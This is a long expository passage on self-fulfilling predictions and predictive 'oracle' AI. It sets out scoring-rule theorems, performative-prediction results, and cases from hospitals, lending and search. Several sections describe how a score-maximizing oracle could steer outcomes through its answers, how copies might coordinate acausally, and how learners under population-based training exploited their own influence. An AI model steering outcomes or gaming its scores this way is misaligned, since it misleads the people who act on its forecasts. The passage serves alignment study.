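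A constructed example could be a rare exception. It isn't, and calculus shows why. At the best forecast, if it is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the loss has to be zero. For the Brier score this condition works out as

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function at p. The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if the right side is zero, which requires either that a small change in the forecast would change nothing, or that the forecast is exactly 50%. Two of the examples fit these exceptions. The factory investors respond only at the 50% threshold, so small changes around 80% have no effect and 80% is both honest and best. In the sandbag example the self-consistent forecast was exactly 50%, so it was best as well.

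Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these coincidences have probability zero for a smooth reaction function drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution. The proof holds for any number of outcomes and every twice-differentiable strictly proper scoring rule. It covers only forecasts that give every outcome some chance, which excludes forecasts of 0% or 100% that can be both honest and best.

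Their forecaster maximizes its expected score by assumption. The theorems therefore show what would follow if premise 3 were true of a predictor, but they are not evidence that it is true of any particular one.

### How large the error gets

The same condition limits the error. Under the Brier score, the error is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function, because p − ½ is never larger than ½ in either direction. Under the logarithmic score, it is at most about 0.22 times that slope. If changing the forecast by ten points never changes the outcome's probability by more than 2.5 points, the error is at most 12.5 percentage points under the Brier score and about 5.6 under the logarithmic score.

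Oesterheld and colleagues tested these limits numerically, using straight-line reaction functions and events with two outcomes. For slopes up to one half, the worst errors they found were as large as the limits allow. With f(p) = 0.125 + 0.25p, for example, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 0%, but the true chance is 12.5%. For steeper slopes, the worst error shrinks because the forecast cannot go beyond 0% or 100% and the outcome follows it more closely. At these slopes, a small error is weak evidence of safety because it results from the predictor's strong influence on the outcome.

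They also simulated events with five outcomes. For each simulated world, they randomly drew five sets of true probabilities, one for each outcome the forecast could declare certain. A less certain forecast produced the corresponding mixture of the five sets. Of 1,000 worlds, 948 gave a result within the two-minute limit for each. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of the worlds it was above 0.138. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities, so with two outcomes, a distance of 0.10 is an error of about 7 percentage points. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in this setting.

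The error was larger where the forecast had more influence (correlation 0.31). It correlated somewhat more strongly (0.41) with how far the self-consistent answer was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. This is expected if the predictor is exaggerating existing imbalances.

In the simulated worlds, the probabilities depend only on the forecast, but real readers have other sources and often ignore what they read, so these figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for real forecasts. If the slope of the reaction function is 0.02, the Brier limit is only one percentage point. The simulations do show that large errors can occur even when the reaction function is a straight line.

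### Can a different scoring rule fix it?

For events with two outcomes, developers can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how steeply the event's probability changes with the prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues use scoring rules in which the penalty for a given misreport grows exponentially with the probability of the event. The faster the penalty grows, the less the predictor can misreport and still improve its score.

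Keeping the error below one percentage point when the slope can be as high as one half requires a scoring rule that penalizes the same small misreport about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A system trained this way might learn to be very careful around two thirds and careless around one half, and no one could sensibly pay a human forecaster on such a scale. Every rule that tightly limits the error provably has this defect, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

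A scoring rule that keeps the predictor nearly honest still favours some self-consistent answers over others. An exponential rule always favours either the highest or the lowest, depending on whether the exponential rises or falls. In the bank example, a rule that rises with the probability of a run would favour the forecast near 90%, and one that falls would favour the forecast near 10%.

Even this remedy fails with three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any given amount of influence, no proper scoring rule can rule out errors of a certain size, and that when the influence is weak, this size shrinks no faster than the influence does. The expected scores of honest forecasts form a curved surface, and keeping errors small requires the surface to bend sharply in every direction relative to its steepness. With two outcomes there is only one direction, and an exponential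 curve bends sharply enough. With three, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the surface's contour lines would also have to bend tightly everywhere, which is impossible for contour lines that go around a large area.

A predictor could instead forecast the outcome under each possible response, such as the chance of recovery with treatment A and with treatment B. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct forecast of this kind always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. However, the predictor can still have an incentive to lie. Suppose treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 25%, and a doctor picks whichever has the better forecast. If the predictor is honest, the doctor picks A and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the predictor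 claims that A works only 20% of the time, the doctor picks B and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The false forecast for A is never tested because nobody receives that treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot, in general, guarantee correct forecasts in this setting.

Their remedy is to stop grading the uncertainty of the event, since only that part of the Brier loss rewards a predictor for making the world more predictable. The developers cannot compute the other part, the squared error, directly because they don't know q. But they can estimate it without bias if they see at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast. If the event happened in a fraction r of n cases, the estimate is

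(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

Suppose two towns react as the petrol town did, and both papers print 0%. The estimate is 1 if both towns run dry and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is exactly the squared error. It averages zero for a forecast of 40%, so the honest forecast now scores better. All three honest forecasts about the bank would also score zero, which removes the reward for a more predictable outcome but doesn't settle which forecast the predictor should report. The method also needs repeated events, but next year's election will happen only once, as will many of the events people would most want to ask an oracle about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has several predictors compete with one another.

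### Rules under which honest answers are best

These problems all come from letting p and f(p) vary together. Suppose instead that a predictor holds the probability of the event fixed at the value its answer would produce, then checks whether that answer is still the best forecast. In the petrol town, an answer of 0% leads to a 20% chance of a shortage. With that chance held fixed, the best forecast is 20%, so 0% fails the test. An answer of 40% passes because it leads to a 40% chance. In the literature on performative prediction, an answer that passes this test is called "performatively stable". With a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable answers are exactly the self-consistent ones.

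Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as a game between two parts of an oracle. (A stop-gradient is an instruction in machine-learning software to treat a quantity as a constant while adjusting everything else.) One part chooses the forecast to match the oracle's beliefs about the world, and the other updates those beliefs to fit the forecast. Unless the forecast is self-consistent, at least one part can improve its position. This result holds only if neither part moves first. If the forecasting part can commit to an answer and anticipate how the beliefs will change in response, it will again choose the answer that maximizes its score.

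The same distinction appears when developers judge a predictor by its regret, meaning how much better it could have scored with other forecasts. They can compare its forecasts with the best ones for the probabilities that actually arose. Under some technical conditions, average regret then goes to zero in the long run exactly when average error does, though the predictor may keep switching between different self-consistent answers. Regret rewards score-maximizing if developers instead compare the predictor's score with what a rival would have scored in the world that the rival's own forecasts would have created.

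Prediction markets come close to honest answers when many small traders each submit a forecast and the public sees only the weighted average. No single trader can then do much to change the outcome, so each does best by being accurate. A trader large enough to move the average still has an incentive to influence the outcome. Some forms of repeated retraining also end at self-consistent answers.

Treutlein and Hudson think oracles of this kind would be safer than score-maximizing ones, because they report what they believe and do not choose among self-consistent answers to serve a goal. Which answer they give depends on accidents such as where the search began. Treutlein and Hudson still see a risk, because an oracle might have to steer events somewhat to reach a self-consistent answer at all. They think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

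### Predictable outcomes from inaccurate predictions

These results show that a predictor that cared only about its accuracy score, and knew exactly how people would react, would not in general make self-fulfilling predictions. The influence argument is therefore misstated when it is described, as it often is, as the worry that an oracle would manipulate the world to make its predictions come true. In the petrol town, the predictor would say 0% every weekend, and there would be a shortage on one weekend in five. In the city that raises its flood barrier at a forecast of 50%, no forecast is self-consistent, but 50% still gets the best Brier score on average. The city then raises the barrier, which leaves a 10% chance of a flood.

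The incentive to make outcomes predictable remains, and the proof for the Brier score is short. The score-maximizing forecast has a loss no higher than that of any self-consistent forecast. Some of its loss may come from error, while a self-consistent forecast's loss comes only from uncertainty about the event. The event must therefore be at least as predictable after the score-maximizing forecast as after any self-consistent one, whatever the reaction function.

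A score-maximizing oracle doesn't always leave the world more predictable than it was before anyone asked. It gives the forecast that scores best among those it could announce, and it can't choose to say nothing. In the sandbag example, the best-scoring forecast lowers the chance of a flood from 80% to 50%, which makes the flood as unpredictable as it can be.

The correction affects how one might detect such a system. Forecasts of 0% for events that happen a fifth of the time would stand out in any long record. A self-consistent predictor's record would show no such mismatch, even if its forecasts had been causing bank runs. But an accurate record doesn't rule out score-maximizing, because in the factory example the best-scoring forecast is also perfectly accurate.

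As a possible safeguard, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a model reliably reports self-consistent answers, people could use it only for questions that have a single such answer, and a desirable one. This could work for a predictor that looks for answers that will hold, but it would not work for one that maximizes its score, because that predictor may give a different answer even when the safe one is the only one that would be true.

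## Self-fulfilling predictions from systems that do not seek them

A prediction can bring about what it predicts even when nobody chose it for its effects. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, illustrate this with an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test disguised as a test of who was about to "bloom" intellectually. They picked about a fifth of the children at random and told the teachers that they would make remarkable gains over the next eight months. When the researchers repeated the test after that time, the chosen children had gained significantly more than the others.

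King and Mertens point to later research that warns against overstating the size of such effects. But the experiment is useful here because its predictions came from a random draw, which had no beliefs, no loss to minimize and no model of the teachers. The predictions still partly came true because the teachers acted on them.

### What retraining does when predictions change the data

Developers usually train a model on past data and assume that future data will come from the same source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop that assumption. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people use the model with those parameters. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

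PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

When the predictor is a whole model rather than a single answer, the score-maximizing answer corresponds to a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk of any model. The self-consistent answer corresponds to a performatively stable model, which need only be the best fit to the data that results from its own use.

One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to applicants with a higher predicted risk of default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers default when the bank charges its lowest rate, and every ten points of predicted risk add six points to the default rate. The default rate is then f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, where p is the predicted risk. A model trained on old records predicts 10%. The bank raises its rates accordingly, and 16% default.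 The developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 16%, and 19.6% default. The default rate rises to 21.8% and then 23.1% over the next two rounds, and it levels off at 25%.

Two and a half times as many people now default, though the developers only ever refitted the model to the latest data. A score-maximizing predictor would have predicted 0% and left the default rate at 10%, so in this case deliberate steering would have done less harm than repeated refitting.

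Perdomo and colleagues prove when repeated retraining settles down like this. The condition depends on the sensitivity ε of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the data may shift by at most ε times that distance. (They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.) It also depends on two properties of the loss. The loss has to curve upwards by at least some amount γ as the parameters change, like a bowl with a clear lowest point. And its gradient, which tells training which way to adjust the parameters, may change at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data. If

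ε < γ/β,

there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to it by εβ/γ or less.

For a single probability under the Brier score, β and γ are equal, so retraining is guaranteed to settle if the reaction function's slope stays below one. The bank's slope is 0.6, so repeated retraining shrinks the gap between the forecast and 25% from 15 points to 9, then 5.4, then 3.2. If the slope is not below one, retraining may never settle. In the city that raises its flood barrier at a forecast of 50%, a retrained model would alternate between forecasts of 10% and 90% forever.

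Another theorem bounds the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. For a single probability under the Brier score, the bound equals the steepest slope of the reaction function, so here too weak influence means little distortion.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated credit scoring, using a public data set of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, predicted default from ten features. Applicants could change three of these to look safer: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. The higher ε was, the further applicants moved these three features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and did not settle when it was too large. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met the theorem's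 condition. A gentler procedure, which took one training step per round instead of fully refitting the model, also settled for small values, although none of them met the stricter condition for that procedure. At ε = 80, Perdomo and colleagues measured separately how much refitting the model changed the loss and how much the applicants' response changed it.

The applicants in this simulation followed a formula, and changing their features never changed whether they defaulted. The simulation therefore provides evidence about how retraining behaves when people react to a model, but no evidence that credit scores cause defaults.

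*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that algorithms with low regret lead to performative stability even without a limit on sensitivity. In the city with the barrier, no single forecast is stable, so the guarantee can only apply to a mixture of forecasts. Perdomo's randomising forecaster also learns quickly. Its average error shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes it has seen, as in ordinary learning.

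Perdomo also warns that a forecaster can pass every accuracy test of this kind and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose any forecast makes itself true, so that f(p) = p, and a model forecasts 50% for everybody. It is right about everybody, but it has turned every outcome into a coin toss. The resulting data would show no sign that the model had influenced anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Developers can easily check that a model is the best fit to current data, but those data generally don't reveal how well another model would have done in the world that model would have created.

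### A model that improves while patients die

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients who are likely to live longest, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them worse forecasts and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all. The hospital now treats only the patients who gain nothing from it.

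Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive for six months, but only 20 of the second do.

Medical researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a better forecast to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rose from 0.60 under the old policy to 0.71 under the new one because the patients the model ranked lower are now doing even worse. The model therefore appears to have improved, although twenty more patients have died.

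A calibration check, which compares the forecasts with actual survival rates, would give a different result, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then the model has made no difference to patients. Either nobody's treatment changed, or treatment changed only where it has no effect.

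The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which would hide the harm. The retrained model would predict 20%, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 20% of these patients would survive. The forecast would be self-consistent. It would also be self-fulfilling, because twice as many of these patients would have survived if the forecast had been high enough to get them treated.

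Conversely, if doctors give a preventive drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the model's AUC may fall because using it helped patients. A hospital that kept the models whose AUC rose and dropped those whose AUC fell would make the wrong decision in both cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that guidance from American and European medical regulators concentrates on monitoring predictive performance. They would prefer a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compares patient outcomes.

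Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations using values they consider reasonable, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, so the improvement in the example above is not exceptional. The simulations don't establish how often hospitals actually make this mistake.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a prediction could fulfil itself with ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model places stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure in that group. Without the therapy, their survival may get worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records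 will not show the improvement, because none of them receive the therapy.

### Mistakes that produce no error signal

King and Mertens think self-fulfilling predictions are especially troubling because they produce no error signal. People and machines learn from predictions that turn out false. When a prediction turns out true, nobody has an obvious reason to look for mistakes in how it was made or used.

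They also point out that a prediction has no effect until somebody treats it as credible, and that people may do so for reasons unrelated to evidence. The predictor may have an impressive reputation, or an organisation may have designed its procedures to use whatever number the predictor produces. This makes premise 1 of the influence argument easier to satisfy than it would be if an oracle had to persuade its keepers. For example, once a hospital has written a cut-off into its rules, a forecast can determine a patient's treatment without persuading anyone.

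Sometimes a prediction affects what gets recorded more than what happens. Since 2011, many American cities have used software that predicts where and when crime will be high. Police send more patrols to those places, the extra officers record more crime, and the prediction looks correct even if the number of crimes hasn't changed.

Varying the predictions is one way to find such effects. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, formalise a test that gives groups different predictions and checks whether their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. The test works in many settings, but they also find some where too few interventions are available to reveal an influence that exists. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a two-percentage-point difference in an outcome that happens about half the time takes roughly 10,000 people in each group. A bank with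 many borrowers could run such a test, but nobody could run it on a forecast of next year's election, because there is no second electorate to give a different forecast.

### Reach

Morgenstern noted in 1928 that a monopoly forecast would have more effect than one of several competing forecasts. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a way to measure this effect. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by changing its predictions. For a video site, the data might be how many minutes each viewer spends on a certain kind of video. An investigator can estimate a lower limit on this power by measuring the effect of any one change, without knowing what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it is succeeding.

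In the paper's model, a monopoly has the most power to steer people, especially if it can tailor its predictions to individuals. A firm has less power when people have other options, and if two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any. Under certain technical conditions, a firm's power also limits how much it could gain by steering people instead of just fitting current data.

Search engines rank pages by predicting what users want, and some of the effect on traffic has been measured. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an online experiment in which consistently moving the top result down changed its traffic by as much as 66%. They apply this figure to a hypothetical website that gets 80% of its search traffic from Google, 70% of it while among the top two results. Allowing for a somewhat smaller effect in second place, they estimate that Google could influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or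 about 30%, of the site's search traffic. All the inputs except the 66% are assumptions.

An oracle that most banks or governments consulted could have far more power than this, whatever it was built to do. Competition would reduce that power only if the competing oracles gave different answers. If five oracles trained on similar data all published the same forecast, they would have as much influence as a single oracle with all of their users.

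Reach alone doesn't determine whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself, and the effect can reverse over time. Suppose a widely trusted investor warns that private-equity funds, which buy companies that are not traded on a stock exchange, will do badly. Followers withdraw their money and the value of the funds falls, so at first the warning fulfils itself. But with less money, the fund managers have to be choosier. If they had ten projects with returns of 10%, 9% and so on down to 1%, the average was 5.5%. With half the money they keep the best five, and the average rises to 8%. The warning has then defeated itself, and the investor's record suffers even though the forecast may have been right about the funds as they were before the withdrawals.

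### Influence and steering

For a prediction to do harm through its influence, people have to act on it in a way that makes things worse. Steering needs something more, which is that somebody or something selects predictions for their effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the difference precise by splitting the performative risk of a new model in two:

PR(θ) = loss on current data + change in loss when the new model changes the data.

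Lowering the first term means learning about the world as it is, while lowering the second means steering the world towards data that are easier to predict. The bank's developers worked only on the first term, but the second fell as well, which harmed the borrowers.

People can use a predictor to change outcomes that the predictor itself isn't trying to change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can help them. The model only estimates a probability, but the schools chose to use it this way because they want the bad forecasts to turn out false. Perdomo notes that developers could go further and choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome instead of accuracy. Training a model to maximize graduations would favor whatever forecast got a student the most help, whether or not it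 was true.

Steering can also happen without anyone intending it. Hardt and colleagues describe firms that choose between models by testing them on real users. Suppose a firm tries ten versions of a recommendation model and keeps the one whose predictions turn out most accurate. Even if each version was trained only to fit past data, one that happens to make its users more predictable has an advantage in the test, so the firm will tend to keep it. Premise 3 of the influence argument depends on a separate question, which is whether ordinary training selects in this way inside a single learning system.

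The bank and hospital cases therefore support only part of the original objection. Like the perverse donor, they show that harm does not require premise 3, but they give no reason to expect a predictor to look for harmful answers. Accidental harm is also easier to correct once someone finds it. If the hospital changes its cut-off, the model will not adjust its forecasts to keep the old policy in place, whereas a system pursuing an outcome through its answers might.

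Accidental harm could still be catastrophic. Suppose two hostile governments read the same oracle's forecast of the chance of war between them. If the forecast is 50% or higher, both mobilise and the chance of war is 60%. If it is lower, neither mobilises and the chance is 5%. A forecast of either 5% or 60% would therefore be accurate once the governments had read it. An oracle trained mainly on crises in which both sides mobilised might well give 60%, even if it did not aim for war or model the effect of its forecast. Nobody could test that effect beforehand, and retraining the oracle after a war had started would be too late to prevent the harm.

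This scenario requires governments to decide whether to mobilise based on a single number. The evidence from lending, medicine and search is about harm that builds up over many separate decisions, and none of that harm is close to catastrophic. How bad the worst case could be depends mostly on which decisions people hand over to forecasts and how many rely on the same forecast. A more capable predictor would be more dangerous in this way if people trusted it with more.

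## Whether training produces a predictor that counts its own influence

Premise 3 of the influence argument is that an oracle gives whichever answer it expects to score best, counting the effect of the answer. Developers train predictors to have a low loss, but it doesn't follow that a trained predictor tries to lower its loss. During training, a separate program calculates the loss of each answer and adjusts the predictor's parameters. After training, that program usually no longer runs, and nothing compares answers by their loss unless the predictor has learned to do so.

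A system can learn something different from what its training rewarded, even in simple cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia-detection program that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both did well in training. To judge premise 3, we therefore need to know whether a given kind of training rewards influence, and what the system is likely to learn if it doesn't.

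### Training on past data

Developers often train a predictor on records of past events, as when language models learn to predict text that people have already written. The main argument of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* is that such records contain no example of the predictor's own answer affecting an outcome. For every question in the data, the reaction function is flat, meaning that the event has some probability q whatever the predictor announces.

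A consequence-blind predictor, which ignores the effects of its answers, estimates q and announces it. A consequence-aware predictor might instead calculate the expected loss of every possible announcement and choose the one with the lowest. With a flat reaction function and a proper scoring rule, that announcement is also q. The two predictors get the same loss on every example, so training doesn't favour either. Their answers differ only once people start reading them. In the town whose drivers fill up early when the newspaper forecasts a petrol shortage, the consequence-aware predictor would announce 0%.

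The data also leave open which world the predictor describes. It could describe the real world, where people read its answer, or a counterfactual one where nobody does. Describing a counterfactual world is safer only if it makes the predictor consequence-blind. A person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight knows that the question is about fiction, and may still choose the answer that will impress their friends. An oracle could likewise answer a question about an imaginary world with an eye to the real one. (Developers can try to train for the counterfactual reading by hiding some answers until the outcome is known.)

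Conversely, a predictor could describe the real world and still be blind to its own influence. Its model of the world might include the newspaper's forecasting system without connecting that system to its own output. To predict what the newspaper will print, it would then have to predict a system that is predicting the same thing. It might reach a self-consistent answer this way, but it would not have chosen that answer to improve its score.

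Past data also don't show whether the predictor is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only the score of its present answer. In training, no answer affects which question comes next, so a predictor that optimizes all its future scores behaves just like a myopic one. After training, the non-myopic predictor's behavior would depend on how it totals those scores. A predictor that maximizes total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes total error does best when nobody asks it anything. Either might give a worse answer now to bring about those conditions, which is the risk described in the accuracy-as-goal argument.

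A myopic predictor would not make that trade, but it could still use its answer to influence the outcome of the current question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls myopia probably necessary for a safe oracle and perhaps close to sufficient. It says many training procedures plausibly produce myopia by default, but offers no way to check. One reason for optimism is a conjecture that self-consistent answers will tend to describe outcomes their readers like. If an oracle forecasts that someone's plan will end badly, that person will usually drop the plan, and the forecast will not come true. Bank runs are an exception, because each depositor has a good reason to withdraw if the others are going to.

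A predictor might also aim either for the best expected score when it answers or for a good score once the outcome is known. In training, it can't act between those two moments, so which aim it has makes no difference. But suppose an oracle predicts in January that a company will fail by December, and people keep asking it about the company during the year. If it aims for a good score once the outcome is known, it could use its later answers to make the January forecast come true.

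Finally, the data don't determine what the predictor counts as its own influence. A causal oracle counts only what its answer brings about, while an acausal oracle also counts what its answer shows about the answers of its copies, which run the same calculation. Suppose a thousand copies each answer one question about the same economy. A myopic causal oracle has no reason to give a slightly worse answer that makes the other questions easier, but a myopic acausal oracle might, because it reasons that the others would do the same and make its own question easier. This could be how oracles coordinate without communicating, a possibility a commenter suggested in 2012. It requires a predictor with a definite and unusual theory of choice, which nothing in past data would reward.

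### Would training prefer the simpler predictor?

If the loss doesn't distinguish between these predictors, something else about training must determine which one it produces. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives an argument based on simplicity. A score-maximizing predictor and one that truthfully reports its estimates both have to estimate probabilities, but only the score-maximizing one then compares possible reports by their expected scores. On past data, that extra step never changes the answer. If training tends to find simpler procedures, it should favour the predictor that leaves the step out.

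This is a good reason to doubt that training on past data would make premise 3 true. It is weaker for a system that already contains a general planner, perhaps because its developers first trained it to carry out tasks. Such a system might need to learn little more to apply the planner to its forecasts.

The argument also supports truthful reporting more than it supports blindness. A truthful predictor can know that newspapers print its forecasts and look for an answer that will still be correct after publication. Such a predictor is consequence-aware, although it isn't trying to improve its score. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* can therefore consistently argue that truthful reporting has an advantage and that an oracle blind to all its influence is unlikely to arise by default.

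### Training on outcomes that the answers affected

Now suppose the newspaper prints a forecast every week and trains the predictor further on each outcome. The outcomes in the training data now depend on the forecasts, so training could in principle reward the predictor for influencing them. Whether it does depends on how the training process uses the outcomes.

If an event has probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier loss of

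p² − 2pq + q.

Training by gradient descent calculates how fast the loss rises as p rises, and moves p in the opposite direction. If we treat q as fixed, that rate is 2(p − q). The actual probability after the announcement is f(p), so the fixed-outcome gradient is

2(p − f(p)).

It is zero exactly when p = f(p), at a self-consistent answer. If we let q change along with p, we have to differentiate p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p) instead, which gives the full gradient:

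2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The added term is the reward for influence. It measures how much the loss changes because a different announcement changes the event's probability.

Suppose the event has probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p when the forecast is p. The fixed-outcome gradient is 1.5p − 0.6, which is zero at 40%, where the forecast is correct. The full gradient, which adds the influence term, is p − 0.35, which is zero at 35%. At 40% the influence term is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so training on the full gradient would push the correct forecast down.

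Ordinary training software follows the fixed-outcome gradient. After each event, it takes the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, and calculates 2(p − y). It treats y as fixed, so the calculation doesn't include how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. Averaged over many outcomes, the gradient is 2(p − f(p)). Treutlein and Hudson derive a similar result for other smooth proper scoring rules. Under any of these rules, the fixed-outcome gradient either pushes the forecast towards f(p) or leaves it unchanged.

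In this example, ordinary training even moves a predictor away from the best-scoring answer. Suppose each update moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome. If the predictor announces 35%, the true chance is 38.75%, so the next update raises the forecast by 0.375 percentage points on average. The forecast will keep rising until it is close to 40%, even though the expected loss is slightly higher there than at 35%.

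Treutlein and Hudson prove that, with small enough steps, this kind of training settles near a self-consistent answer if the slope of the reaction function there is below one. In the newspaper and bank example, the slopes are 0.4 at the 10% forecast, about 1.2 at the 60% forecast and 0.64 at the 90% forecast. Training therefore tends to drift to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. What happens to the bank depends on where the predictor started, but training never selects a forecast for its effects.

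Other training methods do reward influence. In a policy-gradient method, which is common in reinforcement learning, the system varies its answers at random, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. Each answer's score includes the effect of that answer on the outcome, so the method follows the full gradient without anyone having to know f. Influence is also rewarded when a system learns the average score for every possible forecast and then picks the best.

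Training by trial and error is much more likely to discover strong influence than weak influence, because weak influence takes more trials to detect. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, a 35% forecast has an expected loss only 0.00125 lower than a 40% forecast. Individual losses vary so much that it would take about 80,000 trials of each forecast for the difference to reach twice its standard error. In the petrol town, announcing 0% instead of 40% lowers the expected loss by 0.04, and about 400 trials of each would be enough.

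### Learners that exploited their own influence

The procedure surrounding ordinary training can also lead a predictor to count its own influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using learners so simple that it was easy to see what they had learned. (Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes.) They call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and they wanted to know which changes to a learning procedure would reveal it to the learner.

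In one test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. The learner fails the test if it accepts this extra error to make the next round easier.

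The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns the learner half a point more in the present round but lowers its reward in the next round by one point. Training counts only the present reward, so the learner is supposed to be myopic and always defect. Cooperating would mean that it had learned to improve its own future circumstances.

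Learners trained with plain gradient methods passed both tests almost every time. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, even though the loss and the reward stayed the same. This method runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. Failures were more common in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

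One explanation is that the selection step uses results from a longer period than each learner's own updates do. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer procedure that summed rewards across rounds, learners cooperated only if the sum covered more than one round. But population-based training also produced cooperation when it made replacements after every round. The cause seems to be a correlation between cooperating and scoring better in the latest round. A learner that starts defecting gains half a point once and then loses half a point in every later round, while steady cooperators score zero each round. Selection by the latest score therefore tends to remove defectors soon after they appear.

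A similar correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Because the learner tends to repeat itself, it mostly sees defection after defection, which earns −½, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. Defection then looks no better than cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs the learner cooperated most of the time, and the failure persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. However, they had to start the learner with one artificial memory of a bad defection and a cooperative previous move, because otherwise it always learned to defect.

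Their remedy is "context swapping", which moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that makes the next round easier then helps whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage over that learner. Cooperation fell to nearly the normal level with swapping, although it still reached 20% in a population of ten with replacements after every round. All the Q-learning runs with swapping passed.

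Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and more or less likely to come back depending on how much they liked it. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Compared with other recommenders of the same accuracy, those from population-based training changed their users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Context swapping did not help here, perhaps because the copies of the site had drifted so far apart that a recommender suited to one was no longer suited to another.

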